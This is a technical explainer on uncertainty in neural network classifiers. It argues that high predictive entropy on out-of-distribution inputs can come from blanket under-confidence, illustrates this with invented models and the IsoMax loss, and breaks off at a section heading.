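# Distance awareness in neural network uncertainty, and why high entropy on novel inputs is not enough

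## What does it mean for a classifier to be uncertain?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or match a scan of handwriting to one of the ten digits. Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks, which output a probability for every class. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust these probabilities and how to improve them. This matters in practice when a person or another program acts on the output. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of automated health care, where a diagnosis network with low confidence should pass the case to a doctor. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are especially hard to handle. Ideally, a model's uncertainty would rise with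 an input's distance from that data, a property researchers call distance awareness.

### From an input to a probability

A classification network works in stages. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Successive layers transform that list into another list of numbers, the network's internal representation of the image, and training arranges these representations so that images of different classes end up apart. The final layer then computes one score per class. These scores, the logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

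pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence. If a digit classifier computes a logit of 5.14 for "7" and 0 for each of the other nine digits, "7" gets a probability of 0.95 and every other digit gets about 0.0056.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities also always sum to one over the listed classes. A digit classifier has no output for "none of these", so given a picture of a shoe, it still divides all the probability among the ten digits. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often misread softmax outputs as a measure of how sure the model is, since a network can put a probability close to 1 on a class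 for an input far from its training data.

Confidence depends on the top class alone. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With 0.95 on one of ten classes and the remaining 0.05 shared equally, it is about 0.31, of which the top class contributes 0.05 and the other nine together 0.26. A uniform prediction, with 0.1 on each class, has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.303, the maximum for ten classes. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that entropy is subjective. It equals the log loss (explained below) that a forecaster should expect, assuming the forecaster's own probabilities are right. It does not measure whether those probabilities match the world.

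### Ambiguity and ignorance

Suppose the digit classifier receives a smudged numeral that could be a 1 or a 7. Even an expert reader with unlimited practice could not tell which it is, because the image does not contain enough information. If the classifier instead receives a photograph of a shoe, the image is unambiguous, but the classifier has never had an example of anything like it. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, use nearly the same pair of cases to introduce the standard terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could remove.

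The ten output probabilities may not show which of the two is present. The network might give 0.5 to "1" and 0.5 to "7" for both the smudge and the shoe, in which case both predictions have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this confusion in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained networks on a mixture of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added digits with several plausible labels, then tested the networks on pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well. But on the clothing it took arbitrary values that overlapped with those for digits, and the same picture could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data.

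*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the survey that most later work cites for the distinction, uses reducibility as its organising criterion. But more data reduces a lack of knowledge only if it comes from the right source. Another million handwritten digits would teach the classifier nothing about shoes. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a construction with two kinds of input. All the training examples are of the first kind, and their labels are coin flips. The label of the second kind is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, about which the first kind carries no information. Uncertainty about the second kind therefore stays at ln 2 however many examples of the first kind are added, but a single labelled example of the second kind removes it.

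The smudged numeral is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training data or, more formally, comes from the same probability distribution. The shoe comes from a different distribution, so it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers usually train on one dataset and draw the OOD inputs from another, or from random noise. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) did much to make this setup a standard test.

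### How to score an uncertain prediction

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the two quantities within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

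ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ of the n predictions fall in bin m. If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 have 0.6 for both, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The formula uses the absolute gap, so a model with too little confidence gets the same ECE as one with equally too much.

Guo and colleagues used this measure in 2017 to show that the deep networks of the time were overconfident. The average confidence of a 110-layer image classifier was well above its accuracy, while the two were nearly equal for a much smaller network of an older design. This finding no longer holds for neural networks in general, though it is still repeated as if it did. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers, especially those that did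 not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

A well-calibrated classifier can also be uninformative. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes ten pictures: seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time, without looking at the picture, has an ECE of exactly 0. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, makes the same point about any classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies.

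It is harder to score well in this way under a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Machine learning mostly uses two such rules, both usually written as losses, so lower is better.

Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If a digit classifier gives 0.95 to the correct digit, the loss is 0.05. If it gives 0.95 to a wrong digit and 0.0056 to the correct one, the loss is 5.19. A uniform prediction over ten digits always has a loss of 2.303. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true one. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a forecast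 of 0.5 and 0.765 for a forecast of 0.9.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gneiting and Raftery sum it over the classes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Modern papers often divide by the number of classes (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*), so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. On the summed version, a uniform prediction over ten digits scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, and a prediction that assigns 0.95 to the correct digit scores about 0.003.

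*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) decomposes any strictly proper loss into a term for calibration error and a term for the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the forecast is known. For the model that always answers "cat", the first term is zero and the second is large.

All of these measures require a correct answer, and a shoe has no correct digit. For such OOD inputs, researchers instead use a ranking measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two OOD inputs have entropies of 2.0 and 0.4, and two familiar inputs have 0.5 and 0.1, the OOD input has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

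AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the probabilities are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91 percent. Real digits mostly got higher confidence than the noise, so ranking inputs by confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

### Disagreement between predictions

A single softmax output cannot separate the smudge from the shoe, but several outputs for the same input might. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout, from Gal and Ghahramani, gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during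 training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time and averages the predictions over many random passes. Gal and Ghahramani justified this as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. With either method, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts. The first is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which researchers read as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information between the model's parameters and the label, which is large when the individual predictions disagree. Researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty.

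Suppose all four networks in an ensemble give the smudge a probability of 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "7". The average prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 0.693, so the disagreement term is 0. For the shoe, suppose two networks give "1" a probability of 1 and the other two give "7" a probability of 1. The average prediction is the same as for the smudge, but each member's entropy is 0, so the disagreement term is 0.693.

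In real networks, the two terms are seldom so separate. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For every method the two terms rose and fell together, with rank correlations of 0.78 or more. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training set, but Mucsányi and colleagues put that part at 0.45 at most. Young raises a more basic objection, proving that the disagreement in an ensemble depends on how the networks were trained. In one training regime it shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive, and in another it is leftover noise from the random starting weights, on a scale that the developer sets. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude more mildly that the disagreement term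 estimates reducible uncertainty, sometimes very inaccurately. The decomposition is still used. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies it to language models, with a variance-based measure for the epistemic part because nobody has a workable way to estimate the mutual information in models of that size.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensembles on data from unfamiliar datasets, where they thought a good network should output high uncertainty. They described this as measuring whether the network "knows what it knows". The test measures how widely the probabilities spread on unfamiliar inputs, and it would take a further argument to show that the network recognises the limits of its knowledge.

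## Why can a model that doubts everything pass the entropy test?

The test that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran on their ensembles became a common way to compare uncertainty methods. A researcher trains each classifier on one dataset, gives it inputs from another and plots the predictive entropy of its outputs. The researcher then prefers the classifier with more high-entropy predictions. In the best-known version, the classifiers learn handwritten digits from MNIST and then receive images from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in the same size and format. No digit is a correct label for a letter, so a classifier should not strongly favour any of the ten.

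A classifier may have high entropy on the letters because they are unfamiliar, or because it has high entropy on every image, including the familiar digits. A model whose confidence is well below its accuracy on all inputs has blanket under-confidence. On a plot that covers only the letters, such a model looks the same as one that responds to novelty.

### How researchers have run the test

The original version did include familiar data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues drew two rows of entropy histograms, one for digits and one for letters. They did not know the true probabilities for a letter, so they expected only that predictions would be closer to uniform on unseen classes than on known ones. On the digits, both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had low entropy. On the letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as they added networks, while Monte Carlo dropout still had a cluster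 of predictions with entropy near zero, so it was almost certain about some of the letters. They found the same pattern when they trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of objects and animals.

Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, used the same task to compare Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. They reasoned that the ideal prediction for a letter is uniform, since no letter is a digit. They replaced the histograms with a cumulative curve, which shows the share of letters with an entropy below each value. They preferred curves close to the bottom right corner, because a low curve means few confident predictions. By this standard their own method did best, and a network trained with ordinary weight decay did worst,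 with a median entropy of almost zero. The plot has no curve for the digits, which appear only in a separate table of test errors, all between 0.5 and 0.9 percent.

Two years later, Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer (2019), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks*, kept the cumulative curves and the uniform ideal. But they also plotted the digits again, and wanted the digit curve in the top left corner and the letter curve in the bottom right. Their network had an average confidence of 0.978 on digits and 0.430 on letters, compared with 0.970 and 0.740 for a deep ensemble. The digit plot also changed how they judged a Dirichlet prior network, which learns from examples of OOD data during training. It was the only competitor whose confidence on the letters was not clearly higher than their network's. On the digits, however, its accuracy and confidence were low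 compared with every other model's, which the letter plot alone would not have shown.

Later papers differ in how much they report about familiar data. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) compares a compact model with the ensemble it learned to imitate. After training on photographs in 100 classes, the compact model had a mean entropy of 2.072 on house numbers and the ensemble had 2.093, out of a maximum of 4.605. The paper treats the small gap as a sign that the compact model almost matches the ensemble's uncertainty. It reports calibration separately. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines an excellent model as one that is confident on familiar data and unconfident on novel data. But it measures uncertainty only on novel data, using entropy and the share of inputs that a model rejects because its confidence falls below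 a threshold.

Confidence was an even more common score than entropy. In a sample of ten papers on OOD detection from 2016 to 2020, six scored inputs by softmax confidence, one by the confidence of an averaged prediction, and three by predictive entropy, sometimes along with other scores. Only two tried mutual information, which measures disagreement between predictions. None checked whether ambiguous familiar inputs got the same scores as novel ones, a confusion that Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated with digits and clothing.

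Researchers still use entropy to judge models. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained networks to sort galaxies into nine shapes and used mergers, irregular galaxies and other unlisted types as OOD inputs. When they replaced the usual loss function with IsoMaxPlus, mean OOD entropy rose from about −0.358 to −0.22 on a logarithmic scale. They treated this as an improvement and wrote that the mean entropies support their choice of the best model. They also had better evidence. Their plots included the familiar galaxies, and the two groups overlapped less under the new loss. The ECE also fell from 0.0095 to 0.0026 at 98 percent accuracy, and a model that was under-confident on every input could not have so small an error.

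Some recent work is more careful and also evaluates uncertainty on familiar data. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) uses entropy to separate familiar inputs from novel ones, and reports log loss, the Brier score and ECE on the familiar data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares entropy on both kinds of data. In one comparison, an ordinary convolutional network had high entropy on both.

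### The argument

The objection to the one-sided version of the test, in which only novel inputs count, runs as follows:

1. A model's score depends only on its predictions for novel inputs.
2. A model that gives nearly uniform probabilities for every input gives nearly uniform probabilities for novel ones, so its score is close to the maximum.
3. The predictions of such a model are equally spread out whether an input is familiar or novel, so they carry no sign of novelty.
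4. Therefore, a score close to the maximum does not show that a model recognises novelty.

A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. High entropy on the letters is equally likely whether the model recognises unfamiliar images or is unsure about everything, so it does not favour either explanation. It does count against the hypothesis that the model is overconfident on letters.

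Premise 1 holds for the cumulative curves of Louizos and Welling and for any ranking of models by mean OOD entropy. It does not hold for the work of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who also plotted the digits, or for that of Kristiadi and colleagues.

No single paper seems to make the whole argument, but parts of it have been published. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) comes close to stating it. One of its experiments took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on images from two other datasets. Two of the methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, were underconfident even on CIFAR-10, and the paper suggests that this may be why their uncertainty on the other images was high. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for models of hospital records, warns that detecting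 out-of-distribution inputs by predictive entropy is not a very useful measure in isolation.

### Two ten-class models

The size of the problem is easiest to see in an invented example. Models A and B both classify digits, and both are right on 95 percent of familiar images. Model A always gives its top class a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine classes 0.09, whatever the image. Its entropy is therefore the same everywhere:

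H = −0.19 ln 0.19 − 9 × 0.09 ln 0.09 = 0.316 + 1.950 = 2.266

This entropy is 98 percent of the maximum, 2.303. Model B gives its top class a probability of 0.95 on familiar images and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the others. On novel images, it gives its top class 0.28 and each of the others 0.08, for an entropy of 2.175.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar images | 95% | 95% |
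| Mean entropy on novel images | 2.266 | 2.175 |
| Mean entropy on familiar images | 2.266 | 0.308 |
| ECE on familiar images | 0.76 | 0 |
| Log loss on familiar images | 1.70 | 0.31 |
| Brier score on familiar images (summed over classes) | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| AUROC, novel against familiar | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A ranks first on both mean OOD entropy and the cumulative plot. Its curve stays at zero until an entropy of 2.266 and then jumps to one, while model B's jumps at 2.175, so A's curve is closer to the bottom right corner.

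Model B does better on every other measure on which the two models differ. Model A is right 95 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.19, so its ECE is 0.95 − 0.19 = 0.76. Its log loss is −ln 0.19 = 1.66 when it is right and −ln 0.09 = 2.41 when it is wrong. The average is 1.70, which is closer to the 2.303 of a uniform guess than to model B's 0.31. Model A's AUROC is 0.5 because every novel image ties with every familiar one, and a tie counts as half.

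Suppose a clinic used models like these and sent a case to a doctor whenever the confidence was below 0.5. Model A would send every case, so it would be no help to the doctor. Model B would send only the unfamiliar ones. Both models would reject every novel input, so a rejection rate measured on novel inputs alone would not distinguish them.

A model's mean OOD entropy is its mean entropy on familiar data plus the rise from familiar to novel data. This is 2.266 + 0 for model A and 0.308 + 1.867 for model B. Only the rise reflects novelty, but the test score includes both terms equally.

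In real data, too, ranking methods by their entropy on unusual inputs can give a different order from ranking them by how much their entropy rises from ordinary inputs. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, trained skin lesion classifiers with five uncertainty methods and held back 3,289 images that the sources had labelled as indeterminate. All five methods had higher mean entropy on these images than on the ordinary test set. DropConnect, which randomly masks weights, and Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest entropies on both sets but the largest relative rises. The held-back images were ambiguous rather than out-of-distribution, so this shows only that the two rankings can disagree, not which method is best at recognising novelty.

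### Raising the entropy by division

Model A cannot recognise novelty. A model that can recognise novelty can also be given higher OOD entropy without getting better at recognising it. The usual way is to divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the logits closer together, which flattens the probabilities.

A two-class classifier might always give the losing class a logit of 0, and give the winning class a logit of 4 on familiar inputs and 2 on novel ones. The probabilities of the winning class are then 0.982 and 0.881, and the entropies are 0.090 and 0.365. The maximum entropy for two classes is 0.693, so a researcher who looked only at novel inputs might call this model overconfident.

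With a temperature of 20, the logits become 0.2 and 0.1, and the winning class gets 0.550 on familiar inputs and 0.525 on novel ones. Entropy on novel inputs rises from 0.365 to 0.692, almost the maximum, but entropy on familiar inputs also rises, to 0.688. The predicted class stays the same for every input. Novel inputs still have higher entropy than familiar ones, so the AUROC stays at 1. If the original probabilities on familiar inputs were correct, the ECE on those inputs rises from 0 to 0.43 and the log loss from 0.090 to 0.602.

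Dividing the logits by 20 used no information about which inputs were novel, and multiplying by 20 would undo it. Yet on a plot of OOD entropies, the model appears to have gone from partly confident to almost completely uncertain.

With two classes, entropy depends only on the gap between the logits, so dividing the logits by a positive constant, the temperature, cannot change how inputs rank by entropy. With three or more classes, the predicted class stays the same, but the ranking can change. For example, a prediction split evenly between two classes, with almost nothing on a third, has higher entropy than one of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. At a high enough temperature the order reverses, because the second prediction approaches an even split over three classes sooner than the first.

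Trained networks can also be underconfident and still rank inputs well by entropy. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) reports Bayesian networks whose predictions were underconfident on familiar images but whose entropies still separated familiar images from novel ones well. Mean OOD entropy therefore does not show whether an underconfident model can distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones.

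### Does accuracy rule out the pessimistic model?

A defender of the test could reply that papers almost always report accuracy too. A model that always gave all ten digits equal probability would have the highest possible entropy on letters, but its accuracy on digits would be about 10 percent, so readers would dismiss it.

This excludes a model that has learned nothing, but not model A. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, whether that probability is 0.95 or 0.19. Replacing model B's top probability with 0.19 and each of the others with 0.09 would turn it into model A without changing any of its answers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy", since a network can be accurate but miscalibrated, or the reverse.

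Park, Kim and colleagues (2018) published this kind of comparison in *Sampling-based Bayesian Inference with gradient uncertainty*, reporting each method's accuracy on MNIST and mean entropy on notMNIST. Their method had 98.05 percent and 1.355, Monte Carlo dropout had 99.39 percent and 0.665, and an older sampling method had 95.34 percent and 0.107. They concluded that their method represented uncertainty well and that the other two were generally overconfident. Model A, with 95 percent and 2.266, would have the highest entropy in their table by a wide margin. They also showed predictions for a few confusing digits, where their method spread its probability over plausible alternatives. But they gave no mean entropy for ordinary digits, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 1.355 was a response to the notMNIST letters.

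A better reply is that normal training would not produce model A. Networks usually learn by minimising log loss, and model A's log loss is more than five times model B's. Training therefore pushes a network away from blanket under-confidence, at least on the training data. But developers also affect confidence through choices that the loss on the training labels does not determine, such as a temperature applied after training, the dropout rate at test time, or the strength of a Bayesian prior.

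*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes how a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 changes as a parameter called τ increases, with house numbers as the novel data. When τ is very small, the network is highly confident on familiar photographs, and its entropies on house numbers vary widely. As τ grows, entropy rises on both datasets, but more on the house numbers. When τ is too large, the network stays close to its prior, the distribution over weights before training, and its entropies are mostly high on both familiar and novel images. A researcher who chose τ by entropy on novel data alone could end up with this last network, although a smaller τ separates the two datasets better. To catch the mistake, the researcher would need to evaluate the predicted probabilities on familiar data, using a measure such as log loss.

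### What a low score shows

The test is more informative when a model fails it. A model can have high entropy on letters because it is under-confident on every input, but that can't explain low entropy. If a digit classifier gives 0.99 to "4" for an image of the letter A, it has put almost all its probability on a wrong answer, which is a fault however it behaves on digits. The cluster of entropy values near zero that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found for Monte Carlo dropout is therefore evidence of overconfidence, as is the near-zero median entropy that Louizos and Welling found for the network with weight decay.

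The problem matters in practice when familiar and novel inputs arrive together. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed familiar digits with novel letters, kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence, and measured their accuracy. Deep ensembles did much better than Monte Carlo dropout, whose accuracy was low even at high thresholds because it was still confident about some of the letters.

Treating low entropy as a mistake assumes that the model has no grounds for an answer, but inputs from a different dataset may still give it some. In the experiment with letters, the networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. The test counts this agreement as a mistake because no letter is a digit, but a person who had to read the same image as a digit would also say 1.

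Avati and colleagues found a clearer case in hospital records. They trained models to predict death in hospital using intensive care patients of one sex, and treated patients of the other sex as OOD. A logistic regression trained on men ranked patients by risk of death about as well among women as among men (AUROC 0.781 and 0.765), and its calibration was nearly the same for both. Its entropy separated women from men no better than chance (AUROC 0.496). Avati and colleagues argue that the model should not be expected to be less confident for women, because what it had learned from men also applied to them. Other researchers had counted this kind of result as a failure.

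They also question whether high entropy always means doubt. When an outcome is rare, most predicted risks are close to zero. A predicted risk of 0.5 has the maximum entropy for two classes, but it is also far above the usual risk, so a doctor could reasonably treat it as an alarm. A test that rewards high entropy would count it as appropriate caution.

A network can contain information about novelty even where its entropy is low. *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (2023) describes a small experiment on two-dimensional inputs. The procedure takes the highest logit for each training input, averaged over the Bayesian model, and sets an upper limit that covers 95 percent of these values. It then flags any new input whose highest logit exceeds the limit. This picked out OOD inputs in regions where entropy was extremely low. The network's probabilities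 there were close to certainty, and the softmax function hid the fact that its highest logits were larger than nearly all of those on the training data. The paper concludes that the maximum-entropy ideal of Louizos and Welling "might not be optimal".

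## Do real models score well by being unsure everywhere?

Model A in the last section was invented, and ordinary training would not produce it. But researchers have deliberately built networks with nearly maximal entropy on both familiar and novel images. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proposed the clearest example, IsoMax (isotropy maximisation loss), which replaces the final layer and loss function of an ordinary classifier. A network trained this way gives probabilities about as flat as model A's. Unlike model A, it still separates novel inputs from familiar ones, often better than an ordinary network does.

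### How IsoMax turns distances into probabilities

In an ordinary network, the final layer computes a logit for each class by multiplying the input's internal representation by that class's weights and adding a constant. A class can therefore get a high logit from any representation far enough in the direction of its weights, even one that is nowhere near the training examples. IsoMax instead gives each class a prototype, which is a point in the representation space learned with the network's other parameters. The logit for class j is −Dⱼ, where Dⱼ is the straight-line distance from the input's representation to that class's prototype.

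During training, the loss multiplies every distance by a constant E, the entropic scale, which Macêdo and colleagues set to 10. If k is the correct class, the loss is

−ln [ exp(−E Dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−E Dⱼ) ]

At test time the network drops the factor, and the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Dⱼ)

Suppose a familiar digit lies at a distance of 0.5 from its own prototype and 1.1 from each of the other nine. During training, the factor of 10 turns the gap of 0.6 into 6, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.978. The loss is then only 0.022, so further training does little to widen the gap. The factor is not applied at test time, so the gap is 0.6 again and the probability falls to 0.168. The entropy is 2.281, or 99 percent of the maximum.

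If a novel image lies at 1.0 from the nearest prototype and 1.2 from the others, its top class gets a probability of 0.119. Its entropy is 2.301, only 0.020 higher than the familiar image's. If all familiar images had the lower entropy and all novel images had the higher one, the AUROC would still be 1.

When probabilities are this flat, entropy is approximately ln K − V/2, where V is the variance of the K distances. The formula gives 2.286 for the familiar image and 2.301 for the novel one, close to the exact values. Entropy therefore measures how equal the distances are. An image of a known class is closer to one prototype than to the rest, while a novel image tends to be about equally far from all of them. Macêdo and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the logits of their trained networks.

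### The case for flat probabilities

Macêdo and colleagues justify the flat probabilities by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes formulated in 1957. Under this principle, one should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what one knows. For a classifier, they take this to mean predictions that are as under-confident as possible while the top class stays correct. They state that they do not intend the probabilities to be calibrated, and they question what calibration could mean when nobody knows how often OOD inputs will arrive. In an earlier, shorter version of the paper (2019), Macêdo, Ren and colleagues put the case for under-confidence more strongly, writing that IsoMax must produce the "lowest possible" maximum probabilities.

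The argument depends on what the developer is assumed to know. A developer who has measured 95 percent accuracy on held-out digits knows more than which class is most likely. With that accuracy as a constraint, the distribution with the highest entropy gives 0.95 to the top class and divides the rest equally among the others. Model B does this on familiar images, with an entropy of 0.308. The developer would get 2.281 only by ignoring the measured accuracy.

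### From a scale of 1 to 3 to 10

To test the effect of the scale, Macêdo and colleagues trained convolutional networks on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and used three other image collections as novel data. They set an entropy threshold that 95 percent of the familiar images fell below, then measured the share of novel images above it.

With a scale of 1, entropy on the training data was only slightly higher than in an ordinary network, but the network detected more of the novel images in all three collections. A scale of 3 gave intermediate entropy and better detection. A scale of 10 brought entropy close to its maximum and gave the best detection on all three collections. Larger scales did not improve detection further.

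The paper only plots the comparison between scales, but it gives numbers for the ordinary network and for IsoMax at a scale of 10. With IsoMax, the share of flagged images rose from 83.7 to 94.1 percent on CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 90.1 to 97.2 percent and 88.4 to 96.8 percent on the other two collections. The gain was much larger when the networks learned CIFAR-10 and house numbers were the novel data. There, the share rose from 33.1 to 77.1 percent and AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.967. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

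Macêdo and colleagues conclude that the higher the entropy, the better the detection. But some of their other results suggest that flat probabilities are not enough. Detection was worse when they trained with a scale of 1 and flattened the probabilities afterwards with a temperature of 10 than when they trained with a scale of 10 and removed it after training. The large scale changes what the whole network learns, which a temperature applied after training cannot do.

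Label smoothing, a common way to reduce confidence, trains a network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, label smoothing raised the average AUROC from 0.919 to 0.949 with one architecture but lowered it from 0.912 to 0.789 with another. For IsoMax with the first architecture, it lowered AUROC from 0.973 to 0.808.

Removing the scale at test time still matters. In the 2019 version, Macêdo and colleagues report that IsoMax lost its high detection performance when they left the scale in. A likely reason is that a scale of 10 makes the entropy depend almost entirely on the distances to the nearest prototypes, whereas without it the entropy depends on the distances to all of them.

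### Calibration and detection in IsoMax+

The most direct evidence about the level of confidence comes from another research group, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, compares their method, SNGP, with several others. One is IsoMax+, a later version of IsoMax that rescales all representations and prototypes to length 1 and multiplies the distances by a single learned number. They used the same large image network for every method, averaged the results over ten training runs, and scored novelty by the highest softmax probability. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class companion, CIFAR-100, and used the other dataset as novel data.

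| | Plain network, CIFAR-10 | IsoMax+, CIFAR-10 | Plain network, CIFAR-100 | IsoMax+, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 95.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| ECE | 0.028 | 0.525 | 0.107 | 0.663 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.959 | 0.799 | 0.770 |
| AUROC, the other CIFAR set | 0.893 | 0.918 | 0.795 | 0.786 |

On CIFAR-10, IsoMax+ detected both kinds of novel image better than the plain network did, although its expected calibration error (ECE) was almost 19 times as high. Liu and colleagues describe its predictions as underconfident. Its accuracy was 0.956 and its ECE was 0.525, so its average confidence on familiar photographs must have been about 0.43.

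The table in their paper also lists a log loss of 0.214 for IsoMax+ on CIFAR-10, which cannot come from the same probabilities. The correct class never gets more than the top probability, so an average confidence of 0.43 implies a log loss of at least −ln 0.43, or 0.84. The CIFAR-100 figures have the same problem. The published code in Macêdo's thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022), may explain the mismatch, because it computes the loss with the factor of 10 still in place. If Liu and colleagues used that code for the log loss but not for the ECE, which nobody seems to have confirmed, the two figures would describe different probabilities.

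On CIFAR-100 the advantage in detection disappears. The difference on house numbers is within the variation between training runs, but the worse result on CIFAR-10 photographs is outside it. The choice of score may be part of the reason. Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022), in *Distinction Maximization Loss*, tested IsoMax+ with the same architecture and its standard score, the distance to the nearest prototype. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, IsoMax+ had an AUROC of 0.942 on photographs from TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in many classes, compared with 0.817 for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are much more like the training data, it still did slightly worse than the ordinary network.

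The same paper shows that the under-confidence is easy to remove. Macêdo and colleagues acknowledge that IsoMax and its variants produce "underestimated probabilities", so after training they chose the temperature that minimised the ECE on held-out data. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the ECE of IsoMax+ to 0.0034, compared with 0.0038 for an ordinary network calibrated the same way. The distances did not change, so a score based on the nearest prototype ranks the images as before.

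How uncertain a model is overall is therefore separate from how it ranks inputs by uncertainty. IsoMax is underconfident but still ranks inputs usefully, while a constant model like model A is equally underconfident and doesn't rank them.

A developer can use IsoMax for detection if they set the threshold from the model's own scores. Macêdo's thesis suggests setting it so that 95 percent of familiar data passes. A fixed cutoff like the clinic's 0.5 would work only if the developer recalibrated the probabilities first.

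### Evidential networks

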